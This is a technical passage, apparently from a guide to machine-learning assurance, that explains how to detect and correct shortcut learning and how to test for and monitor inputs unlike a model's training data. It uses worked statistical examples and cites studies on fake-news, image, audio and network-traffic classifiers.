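*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular collection of real and fake news on which researchers routinely report accuracies of about 99%. Its 21,417 real articles come from the Reuters news agency, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No outlet supplied both kinds, so a model can fit the labels equally well by detecting Reuters' style or by detecting whether an article is true. Verma compared a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word or pair of words, with DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model. The table gives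 their balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

| Test articles | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the collection | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Later articles | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Articles on other topics | 94.8% | 61.3% |
| Short political statements from another collection | 54.1% | 54.9% |

DistilBERT scored slightly better on the random sample but far worse on new topics, where it called nearly every article fake. Its AUROC on the new topics was still 96.5%, so a better threshold would recover much of the loss, but finding one requires labelled articles on those topics. The split by date revealed no problem, presumably because the outlets kept their house styles. In the last row, length may explain some of the failure, because the statements average 18 words and the articles 415.

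A network's accuracy on new topics can depend on the random starting point of its training. Verma trained DistilBERT five times with different random starting points. The standard deviation of balanced accuracy across the five runs was 0.01 percentage points on the random sample and 4.3 points on new topics.

### Training on the suspect cue alone

The easiest test is to train a model on only the suspect cue and measure how well it predicts the answer. For the castings, the engineer would cover the casting in each photograph with a grey rectangle, train a model on what remains, and test it on other photographs covered in the same way.

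In the news collection, each article has a subject label such as "politicsNews" or "left-news". A model given only this label classified 100% of the test articles correctly, because no subject occurs in both classes. Verma's tests of the linear models take about twelve minutes in all on one ordinary processor.

A high score shows that the data contain a shortcut, so a good result on them is no evidence that a model can do the real task. But the score doesn't show that a particular model uses the shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither of the two networks tested relied on this pattern.

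If the model scores no better than chance, the engineer can drop that cue from the list, although a more flexible model might find a pattern that this one missed, and some cues are predictive only in combination. For example, suppose cracked castings appear on a dark background in the morning and a light one in the afternoon, while sound castings appear the other way round. Neither the background nor the time of day predicts cracks by itself, but together they identify the cracked castings.

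That second reservation also applies to methods that rank cues one at a time. Wang and colleagues ranked cues this way for models that identify apps or malware from encrypted network traffic, whose contents they can't read. For each field in the data packets of 19 public data sets, they calculated the adjusted mutual information with the label, which is about 0 for a field unrelated to the label and 1 for one that determines it. They then judged by hand which of the top-ranked fields had no sensible connection to the task. Addresses and port numbers were consistently near the top. The ranking reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, but Wang and colleagues go too far in arguing that every shortcut, taken by itself, must show some dependence on the label.

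Removing the cues that such a test finds may not be enough. When Verma withheld the subject labels, deleted the word "Reuters" and removed duplicate articles, the linear model's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. (The F1 score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.) Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it only to 0.926. The cue was a whole style of writing, which could not be removed by deleting a list of words. Reuters articles contain words such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and the other outlets' articles contain "video" and "featured image".

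### Cases where the cue and the right answer disagree

A conflict test scores the trained model only on cases where the cue points to the wrong answer, such as cracked castings on a light background. Delzer and Bender show how much an ordinary score can miss. They built image collections in which a cue matched the right answer 98% of the time, trained a network on 800 images from each, and validated it on 200 more. They then tested it on images with every combination of cue and answer.

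| Task | Cue | Validation accuracy | Average over the four combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Strength of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast of the hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |

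Only four of the 200 validation images were conflict cases, so a model that got all four wrong would lose only two percentage points of accuracy. The damage was smallest for gender, probably because gender is harder to read from an image than background brightness, so a model is less likely to use it as a shortcut.

The conflict cases must be new to the model. The network for the squares correctly classified all 16 conflicting images in its training data, evidently because it had memorised them, so testing it on those images would not have revealed a problem.

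When a model gets some conflict cases right and some wrong, the engineer needs a comparison. Suppose a later version of the casting model, trained on more varied photographs, calls 60 of 200 sound castings at the bench cracked. This is the answer that the dark background suggests. To find out how often the model makes the same mistake without the cue, the engineer tests 400 sound castings on the conveyor, and it calls 40 of them cracked. The rates are $p_1 = 0.30$ and $p_2 = 0.10$, and the rate for all 600 is $p = 100/600 = 0.167$. The test statistic is

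$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.167 \times 0.833 \times 0.0075}} \approx 6.2$$

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a $z$ this large less than once in a billion tests. Ravuru and Srivastava use this comparison to screen cues before they run more demanding tests. They run it on training data, though, so it may miss cues whose conflict cases the model has memorised.

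The large $z$ shows that the model makes more mistakes at the bench, but the background may not be the reason. Workers probably take a casting to the bench because something about it looks suspicious. If the sound castings there have more scratches, and the model mistakes scratches for cracks, it would make more mistakes on them whatever the background. To separate the two explanations, the engineer has to test the same castings on different backgrounds.

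A test that finds no clear difference can miss a real one if the sample is small. If the model had called 22 of the 200 castings at the bench cracked, the rates would be 11% and 10%, but the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +6 points. If the cue always matches the answer in the data, there are no conflict cases to score, and the engineer has to create some.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

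The engineer can take 100 sound castings and photograph each one on the conveyor and at the bench, under the same lamp. Suppose the model labels 12 of them cracked on the conveyor and 31 at the bench, with 20 changing from "sound" to "cracked" at the bench and one changing the other way. If the background made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 1 would occur about once in 48,000 tests. The scratches can't explain the difference, because each casting has the same scratches in both photographs. If the model had labeled about the same number cracked in both places, that would rule out the background and make the scratches the most likely cause.

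When researchers can't rearrange the scene, they often edit the recorded data. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue while preserving the right answer, and had another check the result. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated answer by a statistically significant amount that averaged more than 3 points. Of ten cues that predicted the label in the training data, the network BERT used nine and a similar network, RoBERTa, used six. Engineers therefore can't tell which cues a model uses from a list of those in the data set, and have to repeat the test for each new model.

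They also tested words that express praise or blame, in models that judge whether a review is positive. Removing the words made no significant difference in any of the 13 cases with enough data. The models probably do use such words. The edits had to keep the meaning of the review, so they probably replaced one word of praise with another, and the model responded to both in the same way. A negative result means only that the model doesn't depend on the specific thing the edit removed.

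Edits can also mislead in the other direction, because the model may respond to something the edit introduces, such as the sharp edge around a casting pasted onto a new background. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they hid the addresses and port numbers in six data sets and tested NetMamba, a pre-trained network for traffic data. Accuracy fell on all six, by an average of 3.9 points when they replaced the values with zeros and 5.5 points when they used random values. Both methods removed the same information, and Wang and colleagues attribute the larger average fall to noise that the random values add. They write that hiding server names also lowered accuracy consistently, but their results include several increases.

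A control edit helps detect such side effects. The engineer can paste each casting back onto another light background, which introduces the same edges but leaves the cue unchanged. If the model's answers change as often as they do with a dark background, the pasting itself is causing the changes. A person should also check a sample of the edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 edited texts, the right answer was unchanged in 94. They acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed, and that they removed co-occurring cues together, so the measured effect may overstate each cue's contribution.

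Some experiments compare different recordings with and without the cue, which is easier but less conclusive. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained models to recognise five kinds of sound. In one version of the data, every recording of the target sound, such as applause, also contained a second sound, such as laughter. In the other version, none did. They tested each model on both kinds of recording. A model that relies on laughter to recognise applause should do worse when the laughter is absent.

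| Target and planted cue | Fall in score without the cue, model trained with it | Same fall, model trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 points | −9.8 points | 17.3 points |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the falls in the first column of figures that the models learned every shortcut except the clock. But the two tests use different recordings of the target sound, so one set may be easier. The models trained without the cue provide a check on this. For birds, nearly half of the fall also occurs in a model trained without wind, so the windy recordings were probably easier. For applause, the recordings with laughter were harder, which hid more than half of the effect. The conclusion still holds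 after correcting for these differences in difficulty, but the corrected figures are rough, because each underlying score has a margin of error of about 4 to 8 points.

### Heat maps and other explanations

Explanation methods are meant to show which parts of an input led to a model's answer. A common one for images, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, then displays the shares as a heat map. Delzer and Bender's heat maps for the smile detector highlight the watermark in the corner of the photograph, even though the watermark has nothing to do with smiling.

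A heat map that highlights a watermark is a good reason to test the watermark by changing it. A heat map that highlights the mouth is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, because the image may not contain the spurious cue, or the cue may cover the same pixels as the real evidence. For example, a colour cast covers the whole of a tissue image, so a heat map that highlights the tumour can't show whether the network responded to the shape of the cells or to their colour.

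Nobody can look through thousands of heat maps, so researchers have tried to sort them automatically. Spectral relevance analysis groups similar heat maps, assuming that each group reflects a different rule. It worked well for the squares, where the cue was simple. When Delzer and Bender used it on the smile detector, only 20% of the images they assigned to one of the rare combinations belonged there, and for hair colour they got no usable groups. They mostly drew the groups by hand, because standard clustering programs almost never gave usable results. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found it. Heat maps that looked sensible to a person didn't reliably produce better groups.

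Counterfactual images are another kind of explanation, made by intervening on the input. A program searches for a small, natural-looking change to an image that reverses the model's answer. If the changed photograph shows the same straight face with a bolder watermark, and the model now classifies it as smiling, the model is using the watermark as a shortcut. The change has to look realistic because tiny changes that look like random noise can also reverse a network's answer without revealing anything about its rule.

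Bolaños and colleagues used language models to put explanations of an audio classifier's answers into words. They silenced different tenth-of-a-second segments of a recording to find which most affected the classifier's answer, and kept only the top 10%. Six language models that accept audio described what remained, and another language model summarised the descriptions of 30 recordings per class. A description counted if at least three of the six models agreed on it.

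The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", which a listener would have to investigate. It did not report a planted cue in the five models trained without one, or in the dog model, which had not learned to use the clock. But the test covered only five pairs of sounds, and some of the other descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog.

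### Cues that nobody suspected

Tests for a named cue can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. Delzer and Bender planted a colour cast in their tissue images, but the heat maps grouped some of the images by a black bar across part of the picture, which happened to occur only in images of healthy tissue. In the hair-colour images, the groups often followed the colour of the background instead of the person's gender. Small collections are especially prone to such chance matches. If ten images have a black bar and half of all images are healthy, there is about one chance in 500 that all ten will fall in the same class. Among a few thousand irrelevant features, several will therefore match a class this well by luck.

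Automatic searches can find more possible spurious correlations to test. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read examples without their labels and propose patterns as short program expressions that are true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. The method recovered known shortcuts in the sentence data, such as words shared by both sentences, but it can't find a cue like Reuters' house style, which no single expression captures.

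In the audio study, the descriptions for the applause model trained without laughter included "crowd noise" and "beep". Of the 30 recordings, 21 had labels for crowd sounds and 15 for music, which can sound like a beep when the silencing cuts it short. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a strength of the method. The descriptions are useful leads, but it would take an experiment that removes the crowd sounds or the music to show whether the model relies on them.

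Data from a new source can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, as the other topics did for DistilBERT, although an average over such data can still hide it. Engineers can also look for differences in how the examples in each class were collected. For the castings, they would ask who took each photograph, where, when and with which camera, and who chose its label. Any answer that differs between cracked and sound castings points to a possible shortcut to test.

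### Correlations stable enough to use

Some correlations are worth using even though they aren't causal. Suppose 20% of the castings from one worn mould are cracked, against 1% of the others. The mould's number doesn't cause cracks, but a model that uses it will find more of them. The link will last until someone repairs or replaces the mould, and the factory records when that happens, so engineers can retrain the model or withhold the number from it. The dark background, however, depends on a habit of the workers that nobody records and that could change any day.

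Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about network traffic. An internet address may be a useful cue in an industrial network where each machine's address stays fixed, but not where addresses change. The server name is a reasonable clue to which app someone is using, but a poor one for detecting malware, because malware writers can change it to avoid being caught.

Engineers can measure how stable a cue is by comparing it across the conditions in which the system will work. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and a slow one that lost packets. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.06 for packet length but 2.36 for window size, the amount of data a computer is ready to receive. A model that relies on window size may therefore be recognising the quality of the connection.

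Even if the link between a mould's number and cracks is stable, a model that uses the number may miss cracks in castings from good moulds. If a missed crack could injure someone, engineers need to set a separate limit on the miss rate for those castings.

### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

The simplest remedy is to break the correlation in the data, for example by photographing cracked and sound castings in both places. When engineers can't collect more data, they can try to correct the model they have. Delzer and Bender compared five methods for doing this, mostly on image collections in which each rare combination of cue and answer had only eight images for training and two for validation.

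- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) continues training, with more weight on the combinations that have the highest loss.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal signals that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
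- Counterfactual knowledge distillation generates changed images that reverse the model's answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert, decides whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

The table gives averages over the nine collections, using the true labels for the cue where a method needed them.

| Method | Average over the four combinations | Worst combination |
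|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average in six of the nine collections, but it also used more information than the other methods. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, in which the cue had no predictive value. An engineer with such data could train the final model on them directly. A human expert could replace the teacher, but would have to judge several generated images for every original. The method also failed on one version of the tissue images, where the average didn't change and the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

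Deep feature reweighting may have done poorly because it had too little data. To keep the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images that the network had already seen. In most collections there were only 32 of them, and the network usually classified them all correctly already, so there was almost no error left to learn from. In the one collection with 93 images per combination, the method raised the worst accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, more than any other method did. Ravuru and Srivastava found that it raised the accuracy for the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% on about 269,000 online comments, but was no better than ordinary training on their sentence data.

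All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation require labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender took these labels from the groups of heat maps, the corrections usually worked less well.

Two validation images per combination are also too few to choose the best settings. The measured accuracy on each combination can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time on a combination has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100% on it. An engineer who tries 20 settings that produce such models should expect about five perfect scores on that combination. A few hundred new photographs of cracked castings on the conveyor would probably help more than a better correction method, if the engineer keeps some of them for the final test.

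## Testing and detecting inputs unlike the training data

The casting model's training data included both the conveyor and the repair bench. But a factory may buy a new camera, switch to another alloy or move the line to a building with windows, and then every photograph will differ from those the model learned from. Before release, engineers can test how the model handles the changes they expect. For changes they don't expect, they need a detector that raises an alarm during use and a plan for responding to it.

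### Stress tests before release

The list of expected changes comes from the specified operating conditions and from the people who run the equipment. The list for a model that finds bearing faults from vibration might look like this.

| Change | How to obtain it | What to increase |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Record machines in another factory | Vibration from neighbouring machines |
| Season | Run the machine cold and hot | Difference from the usual oil temperature |
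| Wear | Run the gears and seals for longer | Hours of running |
| Sensor | Fit another make, or add noise to old recordings | Noise level |
| Design range | Test larger bearings and heavier loads | Distance beyond the training range |

For each change, the engineers increase the severity until the error rate exceeds its limit. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the test photographs of a ten-class image classifier were brightened. Accuracy was 93.7% on the original photographs (brightness factor 1), 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. If the error limit were 10% (90% accuracy), a straight line between the first two points would put the crossing at a factor of about 1.3. The real curve may not be straight, so the next tests should be in small steps around that value. The engineers then have to express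 the brightness limit as something they can measure in service, such as a light-meter reading, so that they know when the system has passed it.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The team took 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen and applied five kinds of damage (changed brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise), each at three severities, to produce 33,180 damaged images. They had also compared the training images with the distances and angles specified for a landing and found that 36% of the images fell outside the specification. That comparison takes little work and should be done before testing on damaged images.

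Simulated changes reproduce only part of real conditions. For example, simulated fog doesn't include the wet runway and lit runway lights of a real foggy morning. A simple fog overlay also hides near and far objects equally, whereas real fog hides distant ones more. Failing a test in simulated fog is therefore a good reason to restrict or retrain the system, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will work in real fog. A few recordings made in real fog help to check the simulation. If the network misses 8% of runways in simulated fog and 20% in real fog with the same visibility, the simulation omits something that affects detection.

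### Are better models also better on new data?

Engineers often have several candidate models and few recordings from new conditions, so it would help if the most accurate model on familiar data were also the most accurate on new data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data were strongly correlated across models. The correlation held for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard photograph collections, and across different architectures, training set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some simulated changes and for tissue images from different hospitals.

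Many researchers took this as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that gains accuracy from a shortcut should lose it on new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, reply that the pattern often results from averaging over very different images. They looked for subsets of the new data on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. Their procedure, OODSelect, works as follows:

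1. Train a large number of models on the same familiar data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 for each collection, from more than 35 architectures.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out familiar data, and record which of the new images it gets right.
3. Give each new image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and calculate every model's weighted accuracy on the new images.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to minimise

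$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}^{s}\right) + \lambda\left(S - \sum_j s_j\right)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The second is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to $S$, the number of images wanted. The weights end up near 0 or 1, and the images with weights near 1 form the subset.

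For wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images from a new location and −0.77 on 1,000 selected ones. The selected images included animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The rest looked more like the training data, with animals centred and in daylight. For chest X-rays from a new hospital, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on 55,000 selected ones, though the study's detailed results give a weaker −0.46 for a selection of that size. The table uses the detailed results and adds rank correlations, which a few unusual models can't distort.

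| Selected images | All new images | Random subset | Hardest images | Selected | Selected, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 1,000 of 6,122 | 0.89 | 0.89 | −0.24 | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| X-rays, 50,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.83 | −0.87 |
| X-rays, 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments, 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
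| Tissue from one hospital, 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | −0.62 | 0.28 |

One concern is that the optimisation created these subsets, which is always possible with only two models. Suppose model B is better than model A on familiar data. On 100 new images, both give the same result on 60, only A is right on 15, and only B is right on 25. B is ahead by ten images overall, but removing the 25 that only B got right leaves a subset of 75 on which A is ahead by 15.

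Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the models at random, using 60% to choose the images, 20% to pick the settings and the last 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the selection had only fit chance patterns in the first group, it should have had no such effect on the last one. Random subsets of the images kept the strong positive correlation, so using fewer images doesn't reverse it either. But many of the held-out models were closely related to those used for the selection. When Salaudeen and colleagues put whole families of architectures in one group or the other, the correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same.

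This is good evidence that better models share certain mistakes, at least for the X-rays and the online comments. The evidence is weaker for the 1,000 wildlife images, where the rank correlation is not clearly different from zero, and for the tissue images, where the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues write that outliers do not drive their results, but that claim seems too general to cover these two cases.

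The evidence also doesn't prove that shortcuts are the cause. When there are only two possible answers, wrong labels would have the same effect, because a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that the correlation is often near zero for the hardest images. But in many of the smaller selections it is exactly 0.00, presumably because every model got all of those images wrong, which leaves no variation to correlate. They have better evidence of a real pattern in the X-rays, where one group of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) was more common in the selected images (68%) than in the whole collection (61%).

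These figures are correlations across models, not error rates, so a correlation of −0.77 doesn't mean that the best model does badly. If three models score 90%, 92% and 94% on familiar data and 81.0%, 80.5% and 80.0% on a subset, the correlation is about −1, but choosing the model that scores best on familiar data lowers accuracy on the subset by only one point. The size of a subset can also mislead. In the example with A and B, the models do equally well on 60 of the 75 images, so B does worse on only 15% of the new data.

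An engineer choosing between models should score them separately on each expected condition, because an average over all new data can hide a reversal in their ranking. In the solar-cell research, even the average ranking did not carry over to new institutions.

### Scores that detect unfamiliar inputs

Once a system is in use, a detector can score how unfamiliar each input looks. Three kinds of score are common.

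A confidence score uses the model's own output. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the detector flags the input if the highest probability is low.

A distance score uses the network's internal signals just before its final layer. Let $z$ be these signals for a new input, $\mu_c$ their average over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how much they usually vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then the square root of

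$$d^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

With a single signal, this is the squared difference divided by the variance. A difference of 2 gives 4 if the signal's standard deviation is 1, but 0.04 if it is 10.

An ensemble score comes from several models trained separately on the same task. If one model gives a crack a probability of 100% and another gives it 0%, their average is 50%, the same as if both had given it 50%. The models disagree only in the first case, and disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The detector measures disagreement by subtracting the models' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average prediction.

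Engineers can set the threshold for any of these scores without unfamiliar examples. They score 1,000 familiar inputs that were not used in training and choose the value that 50 of them exceed. The false-alarm rate will then be about 5% as long as the familiar inputs stay the same. The 1,000 inputs should come from units that were not in the training data, because a detector whose threshold was set on bearings from that data will probably raise more false alarms on healthy new bearings. This procedure does not determine what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

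A detector can work without the model. Dario and colleagues calculate four properties of each image, including its brightness and saturation, and flag the image if any property falls in, for example, the most extreme 1% of the training distribution. At that threshold, the four checks together flag up to 4% of familiar images.

### Do detectors measure the wrong thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to recognise unfamiliar ones. A classifier of cats and dogs has to divide its probability between those two animals even when the picture shows an aeroplane. It may be very confident if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

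In a test of 14 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, confidence-based scores with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Low confidence was also a poor sign that an image was unfamiliar. Familiar photographs that showed several kinds of object had low confidence because more than one label was right, and the AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar photographs was only about 60%.

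Distance scores can miss unfamiliar inputs for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training data. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. With the ImageNet models, using only the most informative combinations of signals improved the distance score by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like to choose the right ones.

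As the training data grow, the predictions of an ensemble's models become more similar, and this may also happen on unfamiliar inputs, making them harder to detect. Li and colleagues showed that a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's last layer, became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data increased.

A model of the familiar data alone isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs either. Suppose familiar sensor readings are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar readings lie near 2. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. The test should use the ratio of a reading's probability among unfamiliar readings to its probability among familiar ones, but calculating that ratio requires knowledge of the unfamiliar readings.

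Engineers can train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that such detectors tend to do better than others but need complete and accurate labels. The examples must also resemble the inputs seen in use. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class of "other" images that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

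Even choosing a detector's settings using examples unlike the training data can mislead. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that performance can vary significantly with the collection used for tuning. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fitted detectors on several unfamiliar collections and tested them on another that was not used for fitting. Across a series of methods, the score from the usual check, which holds out some images from each collection, rose, but the score on the unseen collection did not. A detector can pass the usual check by learning to recognise the collections. As in the bearing problem, the remedy is to hold out whole collections.

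Li and colleagues call part of the error irreducible, which seems too strong. They estimated the best possible result with a linear classifier trained on the signals from a network's last layers, and a more flexible classifier, or one with access to the whole image, might do better. Some published failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used test included a class from the training data among its unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, but the paper still found the same kind of gap between detectors given examples of unfamiliar data and those without them. Detectors seem useful for inputs that differ greatly from the training data, such as a blank image from a broken camera, but unreliable for a new object that resembles a familiar one.

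### Most alarms may be false

As with the defective welds, most alarms can be false when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of a system's 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of the familiar inputs while still catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

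A detection rate of 95% is also optimistic. In Li and colleagues' test, confidence scores detected fewer than 40% of unfamiliar inputs on average. Even if the detector caught 40%, only 40 of 535 alarms would be true, or 7%.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even when an alarm correctly flags an input as unlike the training data, the model's answer may be right. Suppose a model gets 2% of familiar inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones wrong, so that it still answers 60% of the unfamiliar ones correctly.

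| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | 9,702 | 198 |
| Unfamiliar input | 60 | 40 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would stop 40 of the 238 wrong answers (17%) and reject 60 right ones. The detector that flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones would stop about 48 wrong answers and reject about 542 right ones. Ten of those 48 wrong answers would come from familiar inputs flagged by mistake.

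Guérin and colleagues measured this effect in 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar image collections. They simulated a perfect detector, which was easy because they knew which images were unfamiliar. Even when all the unfamiliar images showed classes the network didn't know, which made every answer to them wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the images were only blurred, brightened or otherwise altered.

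In use, a detector of unknown objects could miss a much larger share of a classifier's errors. The classifier in the brightness test was wrong on 6.3% of familiar images. At that error rate, images of unknown objects account for 94% of the errors if they make up half of all images, but only 14% if they make up 1%. Even a perfect detector would then miss the other 86%.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a monitor by how many wrong answers it rejects, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard. Six detectors ranked differently when compared on detecting unfamiliar inputs than when compared on detecting errors. One detector raises an alarm when the network's internal signals leave the range seen in training. Guérin and colleagues found that excluding training images the network got wrong when setting this range raised the share of errors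 caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

Unfamiliar inputs matter for a safety claim even if the model happens to get them right, because test results are weak evidence about inputs unlike any in the test. Dario and colleagues therefore use three monitors in sequence. The first checks operating conditions, such as the aircraft's position and angle, against fixed rules. The second compares the image with the training data, and the third looks for signs of error in the network's signals after it has processed the image. The first monitor is the easiest to verify, but it can check only what the aircraft measures. If it receives only position and angle, it can't detect fog, which their specification excludes.

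*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check of the signals. The system should discard the network's estimate if the signals lack the features that the estimate is known to depend on, even when the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

When a model predicts a quantity, engineers can attach an interval to each prediction. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. Suppose they want intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time, and have 99 calibration cases that were not used in training. The steps are:

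1. Calculate the absolute error of the model's prediction in each of the 99 cases.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th, because $(99 + 1) \times 0.90 = 90$, and call it $q$.
4. Report each new prediction as $\hat y \pm q$.

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The error therefore has at least a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and so no larger than $q$.

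That 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all inputs. With one particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage will typically be within about 3 points of 90%. The average over inputs is a more serious weakness. The crane hook model's predictions, for example, were 2 megapascals too high on 96% of lifts and 45 too low on the 4% near maximum load. Among 99 calibration lifts, about 95 have an error of 2, so the 90th smallest error is 2 and every prediction gets an interval of ±2. These intervals cover all the ordinary lifts, which puts overall coverage at 96%, above the intended 90%, but they cover none of the heavy lifts, where the hook might break.

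Calibrating heavy lifts separately solves this problem if the engineers have enough of them. They need at least nine for 90% coverage, because with nine the interval already uses the largest error, and at least 99 for 99% coverage.

The guarantee also fails when the inputs change. If the crane moves to a site where half of the lifts are near maximum load, coverage with the original intervals drops to 50%. If a worn sensor adds 5 megapascals to every error on ordinary lifts, coverage drops to zero. The intervals stay at ±2 megapascals in both cases, so their width gives no warning. Dario and colleagues list conformal prediction among the methods for rejecting uncertain outputs, but this use requires a version whose intervals widen for difficult inputs. Even then, a model can be wrong about which inputs are difficult.

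### Estimating accuracy without labels

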